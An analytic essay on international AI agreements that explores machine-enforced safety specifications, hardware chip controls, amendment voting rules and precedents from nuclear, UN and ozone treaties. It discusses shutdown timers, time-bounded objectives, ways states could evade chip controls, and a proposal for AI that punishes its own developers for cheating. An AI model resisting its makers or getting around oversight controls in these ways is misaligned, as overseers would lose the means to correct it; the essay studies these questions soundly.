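The threat could deter cheating even if nobody was sure it would be carried out. If a cheat gains 10 units and the penalty is 20, cheating offers no expected gain once the cheat thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance of punishment. If the penalty is 30, a one-in-three chance is enough. The proposal requires no inspectors or special chips, and it could reinforce any other agreement.

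Its weakness is that the party that might break the agreement also trains the AI. Manheim acknowledges that a system might be loyal to its makers and indifferent to everyone else's norms, but he answers that such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers, and he hopes most of them would not want one. But a government that broke a treaty to gain a decisive advantage would probably want this kind of loyalty, and it would not regard an AI that obeyed its orders as untrustworthy. It might also filter the agreement out of the training data, although Manheim thinks this could be nearly impossible if the agreement became famous enough.

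Manheim claims only that his proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right. It would work best against developers who expected their AI to have a conscience, and they are probably not the ones most likely to cheat. An AI that could punish its makers would also have to be able to resist them. If it misread the treaty, or kept enforcing a version the parties had since revised, they might have no way to stop it.

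## How an enforced specification can be kept open to amendment

Premise 5 of the argument from the race is that the bargain stays easier to change than a winner's rule. Governments amend an ordinary treaty by agreeing on new wording, but a binding specification is also software that working AI systems have to satisfy. After the governments agree, engineers still have to formalise the new wording, prove that each system complies with it, and install it on machines that resist interference. Each step may give opponents another chance to block the change.

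### From proposal to installation

Suppose five governments have bound their AI to a specification like an example in ARIA's original 2024 thesis. The specification allows an AI system at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. Years later, AI companions have driven some users to breakdowns, and one government proposes expanding "harm" to include severe psychological damage.

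A proposed amendment first has to reach the other parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets an executive council propose amendments to the parties. If governments had no other way to propose one, the council could block an amendment by not putting it forward. ARIA's 2024 design starts with a wider discussion, in which groups of stakeholders discuss risks and benefits with an AI model that turns their conclusions into proposed changes to the specification. This gives influence to whoever picks the groups. ARIA's 2026 thesis still lists gathering and combining people's preferences as an open challenge.

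The five parties then vote on the change. Any one of them can block it if the amendment rule requires unanimity, and any two can if the rule requires four votes.

If the amendment passes, someone has to translate "severe psychological damage" into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary into formal language usually have the right syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that every system satisfies the formal rule, even if that rule is not what anyone intended.

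Psychological harm would be especially hard to formalise. A commenter on Dalrymple's post *A list of core AI safety problems* doubts that anyone can tell manipulation from legitimate argument without first specifying human values or solving deep problems in philosophy. Dalrymple answers that people should settle such questions while they draft the specification, with help from AI that is no smarter than they are. The more powerful AI would then stay out of the moral argument and only have to prove factual claims about its plans, but the drafting would be as hard as before. In ARIA's design, people audit every change to the specification. If drafters and auditors disagreed about whether the formal text meant what the governments had voted for, they could delay an amendment for a long time.

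Systems would then need new proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee as concerning a particular specification and world model, so existing certificates would not show that any system met the new definition of harm. ARIA wants to build tools that recheck only what a change affects, but a change to a term as basic as "harm" would affect nearly everything. Some systems would turn out to break the new rule, and for others the search for a proof might fail. Owners would have to withdraw both kinds of system, so they would have good reason to press for an exemption or a few more years.

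The need for proofs also makes a specification easier to loosen than to tighten. If engineers have proved that a system's chance of causing harm is below one in 10,000, the same proof satisfies a limit of one in 1,000, so raising the limit to that level requires no new work. Lowering it to one in 100,000 requires a stronger proof for every system, and some systems will not pass. An amendment rule that treats both changes alike will therefore still favour loosening in practice.

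The governments must then authorise the new version, perhaps through the AI chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure to each chip, with a processor inside that can check or restrict what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how states could use such chips to enforce an agreement. The processor would accept new rules only if enough parties had signed them with their own cryptographic keys.

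Dividing the keys this way stops any government from rewriting the rules alone. But it also lets a government vote for an amendment and then withhold its signature until it gets some other concession. If the chips require all five signatures and one state collapses or loses its key, nobody can change the rules. The parties could not remove the missing key from the list unless they had provided for this in advance.

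Finally, the new rules have to reach machines already in use. Owners who disliked them could refuse to install them, or could restore the old ones later. Scher and Thiergart mention protection against such rollbacks. Aarne and Petrie would also have each version expire after perhaps three months, and a chip that had not received a newer version by then would lock down. Some chips could therefore run the old rules for up to three months after the new ones came out. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips that don't enforce the rules, though the other states would have time to react.

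### Reviews, experts and timers

Parties that expect to learn a great deal can agree in advance to review their terms. The draft treaty on superintelligence provides for a review conference after three years, though its drafters accept that AI may change too fast for even that interval. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

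Finke also recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building could be free of the limit by the time the outsider finished.

Putting off the choice of conditions is sensible, because nobody can yet say what evidence would show that it was safe to continue. But few conditions are both easy to check and closely related to the danger. A five-year limit, for example, is easy to check but unrelated to the risk. People would also try to influence whatever condition the parties chose. AI companies would work to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose, while opponents of relaxation might stage incidents to show that AI was still dangerous.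 Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing to expand.

The parties could delegate technical updates to a council of experts, which could fix a software fault much faster than five governments could negotiate a repair. Finke expects more trouble if the council also decides when AI is safe enough. A government might care more than the council about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or be more or less cautious. Governments would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and might refuse to join. The council could answer narrower questions instead, such as whether a system had passed a test, but then the governments would have to agree on the test.

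Dalrymple instead proposes building the deadline into the AI system, with a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button. A system with a long-term goal has reason to resist the button, but one whose task ends on a fixed date has no need to keep running afterwards. Seizing power is also less useful to it, since any benefit has to come before that date. When the timer runs out, people can decide whether to start another system and which specification to give it.

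The timer therefore lets people change course periodically, but only, as Dalrymple notes, if the specification keeps most of them physically and mentally intact until the timer runs out. The timer also doesn't change who decides, so a government could restart the system with the same specification every time. And if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the system, the parties would find it very hard to leave it off while they argued about better terms.

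A related suggestion came up in discussion of the 2024 paper. A system that tried to be safe under many possible specifications at once might do nothing, or it might keep the world on whatever path looked least harmful. As a fail-safe, its designers could give it a time-bounded objective, which counts only what happens before a certain date, so that the system has no reason to control anything later. This assumes that any harm will appear before that date. A ten-year objective would give the system no reason to prevent a disaster in year eleven, even one it had set in motion, and the system's safety guarantee would not cover that disaster either.

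Time limits also do not stop a system from interfering with people's choices while it runs. In Dalrymple's design, the system's score falls as it moves the world further from the course events would have taken without powerful AI. This could lead it to hold society still, because an unchanging society is easy to keep on course. To prevent this, he would make the system treat human decisions as deeply unpredictable, so that it scores best by leaving people alone. Another commenter could not see how a system could follow this rule and still achieve anything, since almost every useful action has unpredictable effects on people.

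### How many parties must consent

The number of votes needed to amend the specification affects how likely a mistake is to be corrected. Suppose an amendment would correct a real mistake, and each of the five parties independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it. If all five must agree, it passes with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If four votes are enough, the chance rises to about 74 per cent, and with three it is about 94 per cent.

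The same rule applies to bad amendments. Suppose a powerful state wants to remove a safeguard, and each party has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing.

| Votes needed | Chance of passing the correction | Chance of removing the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.2% |
| Four of five | 74% | 3% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% |

A determined state can try more than once, which makes four of five a weaker compromise than it first appears. Over ten reviews, the state's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 3 to 27 per cent under the four-vote rule, and from 16 to 83 per cent under the three-vote rule. Repetition can help good amendments too. Under unanimity, the correction would have a 70 per cent chance of passing by the third attempt if the votes were independent, but a government that profits from the mistake will probably veto it every time.

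Votes may also depend on one another. If the powerful state can rely on two allies, it has three votes and can pass any amendment under the three-vote rule. Under the four-vote rule it also needs one of the other two parties, and if each has a 30 per cent chance of giving in, its chance of success is 51 per cent. If it needs both, its chance is 9 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie expect great powers to insist on vetoes, because without one a state could be outvoted on rules that, for example, slowed down a type of chip used mainly in its own data centres. Their basic design therefore requires the signature of every member of a small group of major states or blocs. Smaller countries could share a single key. The disadvantage is that the party least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can become. States might accept a supermajority rule instead if they were unsure enough about which of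 them it would be used against.

Unanimity also becomes much harder to achieve as membership grows. If NATO's 32 members and China were each 99 per cent likely to accept Finke's conditions for relaxing the limit, the chance that all 33 would accept is only about 72 per cent. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset could be enough, but its members might then become permanent rulers.

### What happens when the parties disagree

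The default rule determines which rules apply after a vote fails. Suppose the bargain lapses at each review unless all five parties renew it, and each is 80 per cent likely to do so. It then has a 33 per cent chance of surviving one review and a 3.5 per cent chance of surviving three. The parties would probably be more willing to renew if they feared a race, but even if each were 95 per cent likely to do so, the bargain's chance of surviving three reviews would be slightly less than even.

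If the old terms continue by default, the bargain survives every review. But if amendments require unanimity, a single party that likes the old terms can preserve a mistake without persuading anyone else. Even a provisional specification could then last as long as the machines that enforce it.

The effect of expiry also depends on whether the limits are in a treaty or in hardware. When a treaty's limits lapse, everyone is free to race. This strengthens the party that expects to win, which can demand better terms for renewing. Under the hardware design, a chip stops working when its rules expire without a replacement, and a general shutdown strengthens the party that needs AI least. The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign any renewal.

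Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every party's signature to change the rules but fewer signatures, perhaps a majority, to extend them. If five parties are each 80 per cent likely to sign, an extension by majority passes 94 per cent of the time, and three in a row pass 84 per cent of the time. But if each version lasts only three months, five years require twenty extensions, and the chance that all twenty pass is about 30 per cent. If one signature were enough, that chance would be over 99 per cent.

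If one party can extend the rules alone, a government could also sign a new, stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for chips in a hidden data centre, claiming that the chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the government cannot sign two conflicting versions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that this would need care, because although a signature proves that a party signed an update, proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

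A gentler fallback would let expired chips keep running under restricted rules. They could do any small computation and perhaps run models already known to be safe, but they could not develop more powerful AI. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take away the permitted uses. A party that lost a vote could tolerate the fallback, so it would have less need for a veto. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely, and they think the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

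Even without a vote, a bargain needs a default that applies if the parties fail to agree. Dalrymple proposes collecting a model of the world and a specification from each stakeholder, then searching for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. His default is a lottery in which one stakeholder, chosen at random, decides everything. A commenter objects that this rewards fanatics. If one person in a thousand would use a powerful AI to torture all heretics, everyone else faces a one in 1,000 chance of torture under the default and would concede a lot to avoid it. The parties may therefore care more about the default than about the voting rule, because the default determines how much each of them can demand.

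The parties could avoid many of these difficulties by using the chips only to show one another that they were complying, not to enforce the rules. Each party could stop complying whenever it liked, and together they could change the rules without having to make every chip accept a new version. Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement would probably be more stable than enforcing rules through the chips, because the others could respond as soon as one party stopped complying.

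They support this with a simple model of two states, in which losing the race is worth nothing and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if moving first gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, which a state with a modest head start might well reach. Because any party could switch this arrangement off alone, it would be easy to amend but also easy to abandon, and so would not be binding.

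### Different thresholds for different clauses

If a specification is easy enough to amend that mistakes can be corrected, a strong party may also be able to undo its safeguards. The usual answer is to set different rules for different kinds of amendment. In an agreement among five parties, for example, experts could repair faulty code alone, and any three parties could change the list of approved uses. All five would have to agree to lift the limit on how far one party may outgrow the others.

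*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that could support this by requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. An update could also change who signs later updates, so the amendment rule needs the strongest protection. Otherwise, if three of five parties could approve an ordinary update, they could use one to delete the other two parties' keys and then control later updates alone.

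This works well as long as everyone agrees which clause a change belongs to. Suppose the world model puts a system's chance of causing harm at two in 10,000, which is over the limit, so nobody may run it. The experts then study new data and revise the estimate to one in 20,000. The system is now allowed, although nobody has changed the specification. If the system belongs to the strongest party and would extend that party's lead, the other parties will say that the experts have changed the agreement, while the experts will say, perhaps correctly, that they have only corrected an estimate.

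Somebody has to decide which threshold applies when the parties disagree. If three parties can decide, they can call any change technical and pass it themselves. If all five must agree, any one of them can block even the smallest repair. A tribunal could decide instead, but it would then hold much of the power that the thresholds were meant to divide, and the parties would fight over who sat on it.

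A mechanical test might settle some cases. The chips could require all five signatures for any update unless it came with a proof that the old rules already allowed everything the new ones allow. Lowering the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would pass this test, so three parties could do it. But many amendments tighten a specification in one place and loosen it in another, so they would fail. A hostile restriction, such as a rule that slows down one country's chips, could pass, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise ban on rules that favour particular states.

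Such a test would also make restrictions accumulate. In the earlier example, adding a restriction would need three of the five parties and have a 94 per cent chance of success, but removing it would need all five and have only a 33 per cent chance. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement, a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive. This would protect people from future abusive restrictions, but the parties could not respond to a new danger, or even force owners to repair a security flaw.

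Disputes over which clause applies are likely to be worst when one party is about to pull ahead. That party will call removing its limit a technical correction, while the others will say it ends the bargain. If the others' veto holds, it will protect them, but it will also keep the limit in place even if the limit is a mistake.

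## What nuclear, United Nations and ozone agreements show

Governments bargained over nuclear weapons when only one of them had any, and some of the amendment rules they wrote for other agreements have been in force for decades. These cases give some evidence on whether a winner would entrench itself, whether rivals can agree in time, and whether a bargain stays open to change (premises 3 to 5 of the argument from the race). None of them involved enforcing a treaty through the machines it regulates, which no government has yet done.

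### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years the United States was the clear winner of a race for the most powerful weapon in the world, but it neither gave up the bomb under an agreement nor used it to rule everyone else.

In 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project to build it and start negotiating (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Neither took his advice. By June 1946, when the United States made a formal offer, it had bombs, factories to make more of them and aircraft to carry them.

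Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer. His speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would know at once that something was wrong. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

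Baruch also wanted the parties to keep revising the line between dangerous and safe activities as scientists learned more, and they would have needed to. He based his plan on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American study that proposed supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is technically impossible, though people believed in it at the time. Baruch himself warned that the public overestimated it. If the powers had signed in 1946 and made the technical terms unchangeable, they would have frozen a mistake about physics into the agreement, the kind of error that opponents of binding AI worry about.

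The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans changed their minds halfway, they would have learned Soviet secrets and given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, then the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

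The Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days later, was just as lopsided. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty coming into force, but only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to give up its protection first, which is an example of the commitment problem.

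Inspections would not have solved this easily. The US military wanted to know what the Soviet Union was building, but inspectors who found out would also have found targets for a preventive attack. Openness was risky for the Americans too, because it could have revealed how few bombs they had. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested a useful safeguard, spreading the authority's plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the agreement collapsed.

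Better terms probably would not have changed Stalin's mind. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely. After the Americans attacked Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, the two men agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

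The American government was hardly more sincere. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The U.N. Commission adopted the Baruch Plan 10-0 on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

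Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers. This counts against premise 4, because fear of a terrible weapon did not overcome mistrust even between recent allies. But it also suggests the talks came too late. Two governments without bombs, or with similar arsenals, could more easily have found an equal exchange.

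### Restraint or weakness

The American nuclear monopoly can be read as evidence that winners sometimes decline to entrench themselves. Some US officials seriously considered handing the weapon to an international body. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union to stop its rival programme, although people at the time knew that the monopoly would end eventually. If a government could behave like this in 1946, premise 3 is wrong that entrenchment is the natural choice.

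On the other reading, the United States never had the option of ruling the world. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and had sent most of its soldiers home, and it relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army from invading Western Europe. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to favour a cooperative approach in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. By 1949 the United States had more than 100 bombs but no longer had a monopoly.

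The second reading fits the facts better. Refusing to start a long and uncertain war is different from refusing safe and permanent control, and only the latter would count against premise 3. The nuclear monopoly is better evidence about premise 2, since it shows that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. He compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A leader that expects to stay ahead for decades sees no need to compromise, and by the time it learns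 it was wrong, it may be too late to reach an agreement.

Nuclear weapons persisted after 1949, though nobody had planned for them to. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* (2026), the political scientist Matthew Rendall asks why they were built and why they still exist. One of his answers is that people disagreed, when the weapons were new, about whether they threatened humanity's existence. The two superpowers had over 10,000 warheads by 1959. Rendall and colleagues argue that deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, so a world that refuses to bind a technology may entrench the danger without anyone winning the race.

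### Two bargains that froze a ranking

The veto that Baruch wanted to suspend has long outlasted his plan. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can therefore each block any change to the Charter, including one that would remove their own veto.

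The Charter's drafters knew that many smaller countries disliked this, and they provided for a review. If no review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on that session's agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never held one. The permanent members kept their powers in the meantime, so they had no reason to hurry.

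The Charter has nevertheless changed. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, because dozens of newly independent countries had joined the United Nations. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified the amendment by 1965. A great power can evidently decide that blocking a popular reform would do it too much harm. But all four new seats were temporary and had no veto, so the reform did not threaten the permanent members' rank.

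Larger changes came without any amendment to the Charter. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing, instead of the one in Taipei, as China's representative, which gave Beijing China's veto. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat in 1991. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members. It also requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Security Council has come to interpret this as letting a resolution pass when one of them abstains.

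The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) fixed a similar ranking for nuclear weapons. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the five permanent members of the Security Council had done. These five promise to pursue disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. An amendment must be approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It then binds only the countries that ratify it.

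Unlike the Charter, the NPT started with a time limit. After 25 years, its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and in 1995 they chose the indefinite extension. The countries without nuclear weapons got stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In return, they gave up the chance to make a future extension depend on whether the five nuclear-weapon states had disarmed.

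The reviews have been a poor substitute. They take place every five years, and a final document requires unanimity. The last review to produce one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the disputes that have prevented one since. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone that the 1995 resolution had called for. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran rejected the criticism and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

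The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survives when its review conferences fail, and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises can accept that outcome. In Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), experts who attended the latest conference also blame all five for the lack of meaningful new steps towards disarmament. The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely shows how parties can make a temporary bargain permanent by an ordinary majority vote, and how the weaker side can lose most of its leverage as a result.

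The distribution of nuclear weapons has changed more than the NPT's categories. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built its own. South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991. After 1997, inspectors gained wider powers without an amendment to the treaty, through an additional protocol that each country could choose to accept. The five recognized nuclear states would probably have kept their weapons without the NPT, but the treaty gave their advantage legal recognition and secured a promise from nearly every other country not to challenge it.

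### Why a majority can tighten the ozone rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and no arms treaty of comparable importance has matched its amendment rule. At a meeting, the parties can adjust the limits on substances the treaty already lists. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. The new limits bind every party about six months later without ratification, including those that voted against them.

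Adding a new substance is harder because it requires a formal amendment, which applies only to the parties that ratify it. So a country knew when it joined which chemicals a majority could restrict further without its consent.

The parties soon used the procedure. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have made all these adjustments by consensus. The option of a majority vote probably still helped, because a government that knew it could be outvoted had a reason to negotiate instead of refusing.

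Several things made it acceptable for countries to give up a veto under the Montreal Protocol. A scientific panel assessed the evidence before the parties decided. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Chemical companies were finding substitutes, so a stricter limit meant changing products rather than losing an industry. Countries outside the protocol faced restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals, but a party that disliked a decision could still withdraw with a year's notice.

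The voting rule also protected groups of countries. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest consumers could block a decision together. In 1990 the parties agreed to require separate majorities among developing and industrial countries instead. The Security Council's permanent members have never accepted a comparable reduction in their power.

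The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for premise 5, because it shows that governments can write an enforceable agreement and then tighten it quickly as they learn more. But the ban on CFCs did not decide which country would dominate the others. A government outvoted on CFCs might have to pay for new refrigerators, while one outvoted on computing power might permanently fall behind a rival. The protocol's procedure would suit a list of forbidden AI uses, such as making certain pathogens, much better than a limit on how far one country may outgrow another.

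### Agreements that disappeared

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Many of the limits would have ended after ten or fifteen years. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany negotiated it with Iran, but it was a political agreement with no amendment procedure. The United States abandoned it in 2018, a little over two years after it took effect.

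The Iran deal got around the veto problem that Baruch had raised. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions came back. But the United States had faced no comparable penalty when it left, so the deal enforced only Iran's promises.

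New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, lasted longer. From 2011 it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The Kyiv Independent notes that the parties extended its ten-year term by five years in 2021. The treaty did not allow another extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and in September 2025 offered to keep to the main limits for one more year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

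Trump said he wanted a better treaty that would last. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) cites reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking. Trump also wants China to take part, but The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) explains that China refuses because it has only a fraction of the other two countries' warheads. New START suited two roughly equal powers, but a growing third power has little reason to accept limits before it has caught up.

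Even these limits may have been easier to accept than limits on AI would be. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are much less valuable once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government with 1,550 deployed warheads may not much want another thousand, but it is harder to imagine a government not wanting better AI.

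Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which discusses a proposed US-China AI agreement, concludes from these failures that the parties should aim to achieve what they want within a decade or two. That seems prudent, and it weakens the fear that every agreement becomes permanent. The agreements that lasted longest had no expiry date, while those with a time limit lapsed or broke down when relations worsened.

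| Agreement | Who must consent to a change | If the parties do not agree | Whose advantage it preserved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Left open in the proposal | No controls | The United States, until the last stage | Never adopted |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent ones | Old terms continue | The five permanent members | Vetoes intact, Council enlarged |
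| NPT, in force since 1970 | A majority, including the five nuclear-weapon states and parties on the atomic agency's board | Old terms continue, since 1995 without limit | The five nuclear-weapon states | Never amended, though four more countries have the bomb |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two-thirds for stricter limits on listed chemicals, with majorities in both groups of countries | Old limits continue | At first the largest consumers, through the voting rule | Repeatedly tightened |
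| Iran deal, 2015 | In practice, all participants | Limits end on fixed dates, or sanctions return after a complaint | Existing nuclear powers, temporarily | United States left in 2018, sanctions returned in 2025 |
| New START, in force from 2011 | Both parties | Treaty lapses | The two largest nuclear powers, equally | Expired in 2026 |

### What machine enforcement would change

Under each of these agreements, a single party could release itself from its obligations. The NPT and New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and even the ozone agreement allows withdrawal. If governments insist on a way out of rules about refrigerants, they will probably insist on one for rules about their most powerful technology. Premise 4 therefore looks harder to satisfy than the number of existing treaties might suggest, because a bargain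 enforced through hardware would require states to give up more than they have so far been willing to.

It is also hard to infer from New START how long such a bargain would last. A treaty can collapse because one president does not answer an offer. Limits built into chips might stay in force without an answer, depending on the default rule.

Rules in a written agreement are also easier to change without a formal amendment than rules built into hardware. The Security Council could start treating a permanent member's abstention as consent because people apply the Charter, and enough of them accepted the new reading. A chip that required five signatures would not accept four and an abstention unless its designers had allowed for it. Hardware would have made it even harder to transfer China's seat. In 1971 the General Assembly could move the seat and its veto from Taipei to Beijing by a vote,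 but if the veto had been a cryptographic key, the government in Taipei could have kept it.

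## Whether the agreement could itself become the lock-in

No government has signed an agreement that AI chips would enforce, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has described one in detail. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it, but it doesn't predict that they will. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" in the post announcing the scenario.

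In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, Kokotajlo says the six put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. He also cites a risk of about 15 per cent that it would end in total catastrophe even if governments carried it out.

The scenario starts from a strong version of the argument from the race. In an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the same group predicted that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Extinction could follow if developers lost control of superintelligent AI. If they kept control, one person or a tiny group would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The prediction leaves out outcomes in which several groups hold power. Kokotajlo and his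 co-authors don't expect the winner to have much of a lead, so the prediction holds only if AI speeds up AI research enough to make a lead of months decisive.

### What the two governments would agree to

The two governments would first order the few firms that design and make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for big data centres, which are hard to hide because they can use the entire output of a power plant. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Those chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each government could audit what the other's companies were doing.

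AI companies would have to publish how they trained their models and what they were using their research data centres for. They could keep customers' conversations and model weights private. With the methods public, dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. There would be a limit on how capable anyone's AI could be, which the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use AI at that level to work out how to control stronger systems.

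Plan A limits chips, training and capability. Researchers might build provably safe systems towards the end of the scenario, but Plan A itself contains no safety specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense. It is therefore useful for studying how an agreement might entrench the people who enforce it, but of little use for studying what happens when a formal specification turns out to be wrong.

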